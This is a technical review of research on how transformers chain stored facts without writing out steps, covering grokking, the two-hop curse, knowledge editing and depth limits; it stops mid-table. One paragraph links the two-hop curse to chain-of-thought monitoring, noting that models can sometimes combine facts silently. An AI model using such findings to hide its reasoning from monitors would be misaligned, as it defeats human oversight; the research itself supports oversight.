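In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) introduced the setup that most of these experiments use. They invented 2,000 entities, gave each one 20 random facts, and set aside 5% of the 40,000 facts as unexposed. They then trained an 8-layer transformer on all the single facts, along with composed examples built only from the exposed ones. The main run used 7.2 composed examples per exposed fact, about 274,000 in total.

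After about 14,000 training steps, the model got more than 99% of its training examples right, but it had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations of exposed facts. With further training, accuracy on these combinations kept rising and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Generalisation that comes long after a model has memorised its training data is called grokking. For combinations of unexposed facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

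The model keeps changing even after it answers every training example correctly. Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing two ways of fitting the data. The model can memorise each composed answer as a separate fact, which takes about 314,000 entries, or it can store the single facts and chain them. Chaining requires the single facts in the lower layers and a second copy, in the upper layers, of those that serve as second hops, which makes at most 80,000 entries. Memorising is quicker to learn, so the model does it first. But the training also included weight decay, which keeps the weights small and so favours chaining, the more compact solution, in the long run.

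Several results fit this explanation. The model generalised sooner with stronger weight decay and with more composed examples per fact. With 18 composed examples per exposed fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio the same did not make it generalise sooner, so the speed of generalisation depends on the proportion of composed examples rather than the amount of data.

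### Why comparison transfers and composition does not

Wang and colleagues used patching and the logit lens to see how the trained model chained two facts. The lower layers retrieved the bridge entity, which was readable at layer 5, and the upper layers used it to look up the second fact. The bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 when the model had only just memorised its training data, but changing the vector there had little effect on the answer at that stage. During grokking, the model mainly developed the second lookup.

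This arrangement explains why unexposed facts fail as second hops. The model can use a fact as a second hop only if its upper layers hold a copy of it. It learns to store that copy only if the fact appears as a second hop in some composed training example, and an unexposed fact never does.

Comparison doesn't have this problem. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 1,000 entities a value for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and trained a model to state whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another. For 10% of these facts, the model saw the value but no comparison that used it. The model again generalised only after long training, but this time it also compared these held-out values correctly. The lower layers looked up both ages at the same time, each at the position of its own entity, and the upper layers compared them. Since neither lookup depends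 on the other, the model needs only one copy of each fact, and the upper layers can compare two ages in the same way whichever entities they belong to.

The researchers then made the comparison task harder by leaving out some entities' values, so the model was trained only on how these entities compared with others. It still got 99.3% of the test comparisons right, and when the researchers inspected its internal vectors, they found that it had worked out most of the missing values. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models at the time, scored between 11% and 37% with the facts in the prompt, when guessing would give 33%. They had not been trained on this task, so the contrast mainly shows how much a model can gain from storing such facts in its weights.

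### What the upper layers learn

Wang and colleagues tested composition on pairs of exposed facts and pairs of unexposed facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats their experiment with an 8-layer model and the same numbers of entities and facts, but adds pairs with one exposed fact and one unexposed fact. The examples below use the four facts from earlier.

| First fact | Second fact | Example | Result |
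|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | (requires further composed examples) | Perfect after long training |
| Unexposed | Exposed | Mother of the singer of "Sir Duke" | Over 80%, after still longer training |
| Exposed | Unexposed | Birthplace of the singer of "Superstition" | Close to zero |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | Birthplace of the singer of "Sir Duke" | Close to zero |

The model can start from an unexposed fact but can't finish with one, even after 3.5 million training steps. Ye and colleagues had reported the same asymmetry in 2025.

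#### Swapping in the same entity from another fact

The lower layers have to store every fact, so they can identify Stevie Wonder from either "Sir Duke" or "Superstition", but the two songs might produce different vectors. To check, the researchers took a two-hop question from the training data and replaced the vector for the bridge entity at layer 5 with one from a single-fact prompt that leads to the same entity. In the running example, they would replace the vector for Stevie Wonder in "the singer of 'Superstition'" with the one from "the singer of 'Sir Duke'". If the model still answers "Lula", the two vectors are interchangeable.

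Early in training, the swap usually failed. Vectors from exposed facts became interchangeable as the model learned to answer new combinations of exposed facts. Vectors from unexposed facts became interchangeable later, as the model improved on questions that begin with an unexposed fact. This match is partly to be expected, because answering a question about the mother of the singer of "Sir Duke" requires much the same thing of the model as the swap does. But because the rest of the question stayed the same, the swap does show that the early failures came from the form of the vector at layer 5.

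#### Passing on an answer instead of finding it

When the model reads "Stevie Wonder" and "birthplace" on their own, the lower layers find Saginaw, and the upper layers only turn the vector for Saginaw into the output. Training on single facts like this doesn't teach the upper layers to look up Stevie Wonder's birthplace, which they have to do in a two-hop question.

Two tests support this explanation. In the first, one matrix was almost enough to predict the final vector from the layer 5 vector for single facts, so the upper layers seem to do little more than convert it. The fit was much worse for two-hop questions. In the second, the researchers blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. This barely affected single facts, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero when the position of the second relation could no longer attend to the position that held the bridge entity.

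### Two ways to repair the second hop

If the upper layers lack training, one solution is to train them directly. After ordinary training, the researchers fed vectors for an entity and a relation into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the right object. They used all the unexposed facts but no two-hop examples containing them. Accuracy on questions that end in an unexposed fact rose substantially after 7,750 extra steps. This repair requires knowing in which layer the bridge entity forms, which is much harder to establish in a large model.

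The other repair, called a looped transformer, gives the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four, so that the model runs one set of layers twice. Any fact that the lower layers can look up is then also available for the second hop, provided that the first run produces the bridge entity in a form that the second can use. The looped model met this condition. At layer 5, its vector for the bridge entity had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the vector it forms when the entity's name is in the input (1 would mean the same direction), compared with about zero in the ordinary model.

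The looped model answered 97% of questions correctly when only the second fact was unexposed and 84% when both facts were. The ordinary model scored close to zero in both cases. An appendix gives the looped model a lower score for two unexposed facts, about 60%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The researchers also tried to get the same effect without sharing weights by separately training the upper four layers on all the single facts. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was unexposed, but fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first fact was unexposed. The upper layers now stored the facts, but could no longer properly use bridge entities that came from unexposed facts.

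#### Whether the long training is necessary

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with shared weights on the same kind of data. It fitted the training examples after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the right bridge entity became readable in the model's middle layers on questions about unexposed facts. However, the model needed about a million steps in total to answer those questions reliably.

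The researchers then added composed examples that paired each of these facts with an exposed one, as both first and second hop. Within 300,000 steps, the model could answer the same questions, and the right bridge entity was readable whenever it did. He and colleagues conclude that the model builds a route for exposed facts early on and that long training gradually extends this route to the remaining facts, so grokking does not create a new way of reasoning. A developer who has enough composed examples could therefore skip most of the long training.

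When they added only the examples with the unexposed fact as the second hop, accuracy again rose late, as it does in grokking, but the right bridge entity no longer appeared in the middle layers when the model answered correctly. A late rise in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned to chain facts. Their claim that the slow and the fast model reason identically also calls for caution, because it rests on the logit lens, which shows that the bridge entity was readable in both models but not that both used it.

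Shared weights also did not make the skill fully general. Facts that the researchers later added by fine-tuning worked as the first hop but not as the second.

### Invented people in ordinary sentences

These models read strings of symbols, one for each entity or relation. Karmim and colleagues instead wrote English biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as birth city and employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The researchers split the people into two halves and chose everyone's friend and enemy from their own half. They included composed text about only one half, so it never mentioned anyone in the other half, even as someone's friend.

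With no composed text at all, a small GPT-2-style model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers then tried nine ways of adding further text about the exposed half, using sentences, structured records or both. Some of this text named the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") and some omitted it ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"). Five of the nine give the general picture:

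| Text added for the exposed half | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as records | 1% | 1% |
| Composed sentences that name the friend or enemy | 2% | 2% |
| Composed sentences that omit the name | 54% | 1% |
| Composed records that omit the name | 71% | 1% |
| Composed sentences and records, with and without the name | 76% | 1% |

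The sentences that name Delia Crane didn't help on their own, probably because a model can look up her birth city directly from her name and so isn't trained to identify her first.

For unexposed people, two-hop accuracy was 1% to 2% in all nine formats. When trained on composed records alone, the model had also lost many of the single facts about these people. It answered only 37% to 48% of single-fact questions about them, so it was unlikely to do well on two-hop questions. But in the format with the best two-hop result, it still answered 82% of the single-fact questions about unexposed people and only 1% of the two-hop ones. A Llama-style model of the same size showed the same gap.

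The 76% for exposed people is harder to interpret because the composed text covered everyone in the exposed half, including the people in the test. The model may have read that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford and recalled this as one fact. In a breakdown by attribute, the model named the right friend only 60% of the time in this format, less often than it answered two-hop questions. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's overall single-fact score of 99% for the same people. The dataset also has only twice as many two-hop questions as single-fact questions. By Wang and colleagues' reasoning, such a low ratio gives chaining little advantage over memorising. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

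### Presenting single facts in the position of a second hop

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can't combine facts about people it has never met in composed text. But they changed only the text about the exposed half, and left the unexposed half with ordinary biographies throughout. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed how the unexposed facts themselves appeared. Their model read short sequences of symbols, and they added a second version of every single fact, with a meaningless placeholder in front:

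| Type of example | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop | Superstition | singer | mother | Lula |
| Ordinary single fact | Stevie Wonder | mother | | Lula |
| Single fact with placeholder | (placeholder) | Stevie Wonder | mother | Lula |

With the placeholder, "mother" is in the same slot as in the two-hop example. Stevie Wonder is in the second slot, where the model forms the bridge entity when it answers a two-hop question.

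On a graph of 200 entities and 4,000 facts, an ordinary 8-layer transformer trained this way learned to combine unexposed facts with full accuracy. Without the placeholder versions, its accuracy stayed near zero. The model also failed to combine unexposed facts when Venuto and Venuto used the placeholder only for those facts and not for the exposed ones. When they removed all the two-hop examples, it couldn't combine even exposed facts. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the exposed facts act as a link because they appear both in two-hop examples and in the placeholder format, and that the model comes to treat everything in that format the same way.

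It is not clear what changed inside the model. Stevie Wonder's name is still in the input, so the lower layers could retrieve his mother's name and the upper layers could pass it on, as they do with an ordinary single fact. Venuto and Venuto report accuracy but no patching tests on the new model, so their results don't show whether the upper layers now store the unexposed facts. On the larger graph of 2,000 entities, the model had begun to combine unexposed facts but had not reached full accuracy when training ended.

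Even so, the experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can combine facts it has never seen in a composed example. The claim that exposure is necessary holds for the formats that Karmim and colleagues tried, but not for transformers in general. In the setups that fail, nothing in training pushes the model to make unexposed facts available for the second lookup. Shared weights make these facts available by giving both lookups the same store, and training layers 6 to 8 directly does so by writing the facts where the second lookup takes place. The placeholder format presumably has a similar effect in some other way.

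### Longer chains need many more examples

In Karmim and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on three-hop questions was only 1% to 2% even for exposed people. The composed text covered just two hops, and the skill did not extend to a third. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many training questions a model needs when they do have the right length. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on invented people linked by relations such as "instructor" and "advisor". The test consisted of questions missing from the training data, and they counted a task as learned if accuracy exceeded 80%. With 500 people and 20 relations, the results were:

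| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible questions | 40,000 | 800,000 | 16 million |
| Training questions that sufficed | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Share of possible questions | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Each extra hop required about ten times as many examples. The 80% threshold makes little difference, because the model went almost directly from failure to success. It answered 6.3% of the test questions correctly after training on 1 million four-hop questions, and 100% after training on 2 million. The researchers describe the growth as exponential, although they tested only three lengths. In a smaller dataset with 10 relations, the number of examples needed grew four- to fivefold per hop.

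The number of possible questions grows even faster than the number of examples required. A chain of k hops can combine R relations in R^k ways, so with 20 relations each extra hop multiplies the possibilities by 20. To check whether this was the cause, Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question. The chain still had four facts, but the model now learned the task from 20,000 examples. It is therefore mainly the variety of relation combinations that makes long chains expensive, and not the number of lookups. (Longer chains also need more layers.)

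The order of training made a large difference. When the model trained first on two-hop questions, with three-hop questions added next and four-hop questions last, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Counting the 132,000 shorter questions, the total was about a ninth of the original amount. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped only slightly.

Patching suggested why the curriculum helped. Without it, the lookups for the first three hops all emerged around step 17,000. With it, the model learned the first lookup early, in its lowest layers, and then built the later ones on top of it. Even with the curriculum, the number of examples required still grew with the number of hops, from 40,000 for three-hop questions to 100,000 for four-hop questions.

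Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, needed as many examples as the small one, and so did a small GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text.

### From small models to large ones

Large language models train on text that mixes composed and single facts in unknown proportions, and the proportion in these experiments is probably unusual. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses 7.2 composed facts per single fact, but cites an estimate of about 0.5 for a question set based on Wikipedia. To test real facts at the higher ratio, the researchers had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata, covering around 100 well-connected people. On these facts, a looped GPT-style model got 79% right when only the second fact was unexposed and 66% when both were. So the repair also works with real facts, but only in a selection that resembles the synthetic data.

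The placeholder format may be harder to transfer to ordinary text. In a fixed sequence of three symbols, the slot a fact occupies matters a great deal, whereas in ordinary text facts already appear in every position. Karmim and colleagues used biographies in five wordings, each with the details in a different order, but their models still failed on unexposed people.

A fact counts as exposed if it has taken part in any composed example, so Gemini 3 Pro's success on Greenblatt's unusual combinations is compatible with the importance of exposure. His Nobel Prize question ends in a fact about a given year's winner, and many people have written sentences that identify a prizewinner indirectly, through a year, such as "the author who won the prize the year the war ended". A large training corpus probably contains many such sentences for a famous fact.

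If the same rule holds for large models, they should fail most often when the second fact is one they recall reliably but that rarely appeared as a second hop in training. This might partly explain why models scored 5% on SOCRATES when the bridge entity was a year. Researchers could check this in a model whose training text is public by counting how often each fact occurs there as a second hop.

Natural text can also place related facts near each other without composing them, which the synthetic data does not do. For example, a long article may state that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and name his mother a few paragraphs later. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether training on related facts that appear close together could replace training on composed examples.

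## Why newly taught facts can be stated but not used

Developers can teach an existing model new facts by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small amount of new text. Afterwards the model can usually state a new fact, but it often fails to use it as one step in answering a two-hop question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans named this failure the two-hop curse in a 2024 paper whose title said that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. They later revised the paper to draw a more limited conclusion and renamed it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

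### Two invented facts

The researchers invented 693 short chains of facts about fictional characters. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They wrote questions and answers about each fact in 30 wordings and used them to fine-tune four models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, they also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") in the training data, to train the models to combine facts. They then tested the models on the same kind of question about the other 243 chains, whose facts had appeared only separately in the training data.

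The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well on the test when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Llama and Qwen assigned the correct city about as much probability as an answer taken from a different question, so there was no sign of partial success either.

This looks like the failure on unexposed facts in models trained from scratch. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their data may have done too little to make the models learn to chain facts, because each bridge entity appeared in two single facts and at most one two-hop question.

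Researchers also tested whether the model had stored the facts in the wrong order. If facts were scattered evenly across the layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second in about half of the chains, so wrong ordering alone should leave accuracy near 50%. To force the right order, they taught Llama the first-hop facts using only layers 0 to 12 and the second-hop facts using only layers 12 to 24. Llama still failed to combine the facts, although this training also made it worse at recalling single facts.

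In another attempt, they rewarded the model during training for making the bridge entity readable at layer 10. The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on new ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a readable bridge entity would have been enough.

### Related facts in one document

Karmim and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to combine facts just from having them close together in its training data. In their next experiment, Balesni and colleagues always put both facts of a chain in the same training document, and Llama's accuracy on the two-hop questions rose above zero. Accuracy could fall again when the researchers put other material between the two facts, though the right answers remained more probable than chance.

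This is weak evidence of chaining, because if "Russ" and the city "Showing" always appear in the same document, the model can learn to predict the city from Russ without going through Hay. Balesni and colleagues offer this explanation themselves.

Documents also end up side by side because developers usually pack several into each training sequence to avoid wasting computation. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining three small models on the Wikipedia articles behind a set of multi-hop questions, packing together articles that the dataset listed for the same question. With two articles per sequence instead of one, accuracy on the HotpotQA questions rose from 59% to 64% for Gemma 2 2B, from 57% to 65% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 64% to 72% for Llama 3.1 8B.

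The gain occurred only when the model could attend across articles in the same sequence and the groupings changed on every pass through the data. When the same articles stayed together in the same order throughout training, Gemma scored 57%, slightly below its result without packing. Large groups also increased errors. With ten articles per sequence, Gemma got the content wrong in 47% of the articles whose titles it had recalled correctly, compared with 16% without packing.

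These models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering, so the bridge entity could appear in the text. Despite the paper's title, this is not latent composition in the sense used here. Packing clearly improved their recall, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped them combine facts within one forward pass.

### One invented fact and one real one

Balesni and colleagues' last experiment led them to soften their conclusion. They taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, for instance that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked about something it might already know, such as who created that language. Feng and colleagues had introduced this kind of test, along with a framework for the circuits that draw conclusions from newly taught facts, which they call extractive structures. Feng and colleagues' results covered only one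 type of entity, so Balesni and colleagues used 17 sets of facts on different subjects.

Without writing intermediate steps, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs of facts it recalled.

Some of these answers were probably guesses. Shi reran the test with 18 such sets and also measured accuracy before fine-tuning, when the models knew nothing about the fictional people. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 8% to 17% in Llama 3 8B, but only from 9% to 11% in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result still counts against a strict two-hop curse, because the model could not have learned both Nadia's language and who created it from the same document. The revised paper therefore limits its claim of complete failure to cases where both facts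 are new and appear in separate documents.

Balesni and colleagues were interested in the curse because it might matter for oversight. If models had to write out their intermediate steps to combine facts, people could look for harmful plans in their chain of thought. The experiment with two invented facts seems to support this hope, but the one with a single invented fact shows that a model can sometimes combine facts without writing out the steps. Success on real facts can also mislead, since the model may have seen those facts together in training. The researchers recommend testing oversight directly, by having one model monitor the written reasoning of others as they carry out whole tasks.

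### Ripple effects of editing a fact

The same problem appears when a developer changes a fact already stored in the model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to state that gelato comes from Portugal instead of Italy. The model's answer for the capital of gelato's country of origin should then change from Rome to Lisbon. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. In one of Shi's tests, Qwen2.5-7B's answer was still "Rome" after fine-tuning on this edit. After another edit, which moved the band The Fireballs to England, the model's answer for the head of state of the band's country was "England".

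Some editing methods fail on multi-hop questions because they change only a few layers. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens with ROME, the method Meng and colleagues used to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME changes an early layer so that it responds to the edited subject. If the edited fact is the second hop, its subject is the bridge entity, which the model may not resolve until after that layer. In that case, the model uses the old fact. Methods that edit a late layer can fail when the edited fact is the first hop, because the model may need it before reaching that layer.

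Shi found the expected pattern with AlphaEdit, another method that edits early layers. After editing, Qwen2.5-7B answered 58% of two-hop questions correctly when only the first fact had changed, and 9% when only the second had.

#### Practice questions as a remedy

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, so its failures need a different explanation. One view is that the model lacks practice in reasoning with the new fact. Yao, Fang and colleagues studied failures in unedited models and concluded that the bridge entity sometimes fails to reach the last position of the prompt or reaches it too weakly to trigger the second lookup. Their method, CaKE, therefore adds practice questions to the training data. If the new fact is that someone is now a citizen of Japan, the training data might include a description of a book that mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, followed by a question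 about which page mentions that person's country.

On the MQuAKE questions, Llama 3 8B reached 57% accuracy with CaKE, 28% with ordinary fine-tuning and 18% with ROME. CaKE's advantage was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter version, at 65% against 53%.

Gao and colleagues (2026) also treat updating a model's knowledge as a reasoning problem. According to Shi, their method, called self-distillation, has the model write multi-hop questions about a new fact, answer them with the fact in the prompt, and then train on those answers.

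### What the second hop reads after fine-tuning

Shi argues that the model can already reason well enough and that fine-tuning stores the new fact in the wrong form. He separates two kinds of question that MQuAKE mixes. If the edited fact is the last hop, the answer is the new object itself, which is what the model was trained to output. Models given plain fine-tuning answered 81% to 89% of these correctly. If the edited fact comes first, the new object is the bridge entity, and the answer comes from an older fact about it. On 213 such questions, fine-tuned models scored about 30%. Before the edit, the same models had correctly answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions about the original facts.

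#### The reading window

In the experiment described earlier, pasting a vector for the bridge entity at the end of a phrase such as "the country where gelato originated" helped only in the early and middle layers, which shows where the second hop starts to read the bridge entity. To find where it stops, Shi blocked attention to this position from a chosen layer upwards. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, blocking it from layer 22 left 86% of the correct answers intact, and blocking it from layer 24 left 99%. The second hop therefore seems to read from this position until about layer 24. Shi calls the range of layers where this reading happens the "reading window".

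Blocking attention from the early layers removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers across the three models. The other correct answers did not depend on reading this position in the middle layers, and some may have come from shortcuts.

Shi then checked what this position contained after fine-tuning. For comparison, he ran the unedited model on a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Portugal", and took the vector for the new entity. At layer 24, the vector in the test question was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of cases before fine-tuning and in only 38% after. So a model can output "Portugal" when asked where gelato comes from, while its vector for "the country where gelato originated" is still closer to Italy.

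#### Replacing the vector

To test whether this causes the failures, Shi replaced the vector at a layer inside the window with the unedited model's vector for the new entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the method used to teach the fact, to 54–55%. Using a vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The unedited model had scored 51% on questions in the same format about facts it already stored, so correcting one vector closed the gap. The same replacement brought accuracy to 35–45% in Llama 3 8B and 45–51% in Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that the models still store the second fact and can retrieve it when the bridge entity is represented in a suitable form.

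Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached a related diagnosis in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They taught six models biomedical and academic facts that the models had hardly known before. The models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the two-hop questions correctly. Copying the subject's vector from one layer to another within the same question multiplied that accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. For Qwen2.5-7B on the biomedical facts, accuracy rose from 12% to 50%.

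As with back-patching, these figures are an upper limit, because the researchers used the most effective layers. But a vector from an unrelated fact raised accuracy only to 19%, so most of the gain came from the vector's content. The useful vectors came from both early and late layers and worked when pasted into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model often fails to route the information to the middle layers, where it is needed for the two-hop question. The information is in early layers too, so the problem isn't simply that the model finds it too late.

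### Training the bridge position directly

Shi's remedy, called LEGIBLE, trains the model to form the right vector at the bridge position. It adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_LM + w (L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and w sets the weight of the added terms. The main addition is

L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

Here s is the subject (gelato), o is the new object (Portugal), and d(s) is a phrase such as "the country of origin of gelato". The vector h_t(d(s)) comes from layer t of the model being trained, at the end of that phrase. The vector e_t(o) comes from the same layer of the original model when it reads "This is about Portugal". The loss falls as the two vectors become more alike. L_keep penalises changes to the vectors for other subjects of the same relation, so that training doesn't also change pizza's country of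 origin to Portugal, for example. Shi sets t to the layer where the reading window ends and uses no multi-hop questions in training.

The results on the 213 questions in which the new object is the bridge entity were:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original facts) | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
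| Self-distillation | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The scoring is lenient because it accepts a correct answer anywhere in a short output and lets the model try two versions of each question. Under stricter scoring, the Qwen2.5-7B figures fell to 50% for LEGIBLE, 35% for the original facts and 15% for plain fine-tuning, but their ranking stayed the same.

To test whether any extra training signal would work, Shi changed only the target vector. When the target was the direction that makes the model output "Portugal", accuracy was only 22% to 23%. The target therefore has to resemble the model's representation of the entity when the name appears in the input, and making the model more likely to output the name is not enough.

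LEGIBLE also raised accuracy on Shi's version of Balesni and colleagues' test with one invented fact, from 17% to 49% in Llama 3 8B and from 11% to 41% in Qwen2.5-7B. When the question named the real entity directly, the models scored 67% and 66%, so those scores are a realistic ceiling.

Surprisingly, a newly taught fact can work better than one from pretraining. Shi suggests that models also store many facts from pretraining in a form that is easier to state than to use. To test this, he used LEGIBLE to teach Qwen2.5-7B facts it had already learned. On two-hop questions with new second hops, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, whereas plain fine-tuning on the same facts lowered it to 57%. Plain fine-tuning can evidently make a fact less usable even when it adds nothing new.

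The method has side effects. After an edit, Qwen2.5-7B still correctly answered 66% of the questions it had previously got right about the same relation for other subjects. Plain fine-tuning preserved 42% of these correct answers, and AlphaEdit preserved 98%.

### Does the model lack practice?

The table suggests that a modest amount of reasoning practice does not solve the problem. CaKE did about as well as plain fine-tuning, and self-distillation did only a little better. CaKE's earlier success on MQuAKE is compatible with these results, because 241 of the 300 two-hop cases in Shi's main Qwen test end in the edited object. A method can do well on such questions without improving on those where the new object is the bridge. In Shi's runs, CaKE scored 4 to 7 points higher than plain fine-tuning on the mixed set.

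CaKE's practice questions may also give the model too little practice at the second lookup, which is the step that fails in the test. In the book example, the prompt gives the page number for Japan, so the model can match the name to the prompt and doesn't need to look up a stored fact about Japan.

The results leave open whether more practice would help. Small models trained from scratch learn to compose facts from examples, but they need many composed examples for each fact, and CaKE and self-distillation supply only a few per edit.

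Dai and colleagues' own remedy has had mixed results. They trained the middle layers to match the model's later layers at the subject's position. This nearly doubled two-hop accuracy in two small Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about 20% in two small Llama 3.2 models. In Shi's test, the same method scored 11% to 25%, below plain fine-tuning. The two groups used different models and facts, and Shi made one edit at a time, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

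Shi's paper is a single-author preprint, and all the figures in the table, including those for rival methods, come from its own runs. Dai and colleagues' patching results independently support the view that new facts often fail to reach the middle layers, but they do not test LEGIBLE, whose results need independent replication.

### When both facts are new

LEGIBLE works only if the model already knows the bridge entity. The original model's vector for "Portugal" can lead to Lisbon because the model learned about Portugal during pretraining. Its vector for the fictional Hay contains nothing about her birthplace, so there is no suitable target to copy. Shi's experiments therefore do not show how to fix the complete failure that Balesni and colleagues found with two invented facts.

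However, Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis for that failure is similar to Shi's. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but "Hay" is an input when it learns where Hay was born. A two-hop question uses the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, and nothing in training ensures that the vector for Hay is the same in both roles. Writing out the steps avoids the mismatch. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* likewise found that small models succeed when an entity has a consistent vector across contexts.

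*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tests a simple way to bring the two forms together. It adds training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, so the model would see "Hay" and have to answer "Hay". In synthetic settings, models trained this way could combine facts that they had never seen in a composed example. These results don't show whether the method would help a large pretrained model with Russ and Hay, since such a model has many other ways to represent a name.

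The facts a model already has may also differ in how well they combine with new ones. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences after fine-tuning, from inert ones, which the model can only recall. It tests a looser inference than a two-hop question, such as whether a model that has learned to answer "crab" for Paris also answers "crab" for Munich. Facts supported such inferences better if a linear map could extract them from the model before fine-tuning. Whether a linear map could do this predicted generalisation better than recall did, even after controls for how common the subjects were and how many facts each relation had.

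## How many steps fit into one forward pass

Even when a model stores every fact in a usable form, it has a limited number of layers in which to use them. Suppose the prompt is "The birthplace of the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A model that follows the chain has to find Stevie Wonder, then his mother, Lula, then her birthplace. Each lookup needs the result of the previous one, so it has to happen in later layers. If a lookup takes two layers, a 12-layer model can make at most six in a row.

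Longer chains don't always need proportionally more layers. It depends on whether the facts are in the prompt or in the weights.

### Doubling when the links are in the prompt

Suppose a prompt lists eight links, from A→B and B→C up to H→I, and the task is to find where eight hops from A lead. Following the links one at a time takes eight rounds. But each link has its own position in the prompt, and the model processes all positions at the same time. A position can use information only from earlier ones, so assume the list begins with H→I and ends with A→B.

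At first, the vector at each position records where one hop leads. In each round, every position finds the entity it has reached so far and copies what that entity's position has recorded. A's position starts with B and B's position starts with C, so after one round A's position has C, which is two hops away. Every other position has also moved two hops along, so the next round takes A's position four hops along:

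| | A's position | C's position | E's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | D | F |
| After round 1 | C | E | G |
| After round 2 | E | G | I |
| After round 3 | I | (chain ends) | (chain ends) |

Eight hops take three rounds because 2³ = 8, and about a thousand hops would take ten.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies how many steps a transformer can take in one forward pass, using strings of letters. One hop means going back to the last earlier occurrence of the current letter and taking the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to the "b" after the previous "a", and that "b" leads to the "c" after the previous "b". The paper proves that a transformer can make k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. Five layers are therefore enough for eight hops, with two for the first hop and one for each doubling.

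They then trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters and up to 16 hops. Models with four layers could follow up to four hops, those with five could follow eight, and those with six could follow 16. The attention patterns also matched the intermediate steps of the proof, so the models seem to have learned to double the number of hops they cover with each added layer. By contrast, recurrent networks, which read the string in order, need a layer for every hop unless their internal state is very large. The researchers show that this limit also applies to Mamba.

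### Facts in the weights take one layer after another

Yao and colleagues studied the 12-layer model that had learned four-hop questions about invented people from a very large training set. They trained simple classifiers to read the three bridge entities and the answer from the model's vectors, and found all four only at the last position. They then replaced the vector there with one from a question in which one of the four entities was different. Changing the first entity had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing the third or fourth mattered in higher layers. The model was therefore working through the hops in order, from lower to higher layers, at a single position.

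In a preliminary experiment, they also trained shallower models on a smaller dataset. The accuracies were:

| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
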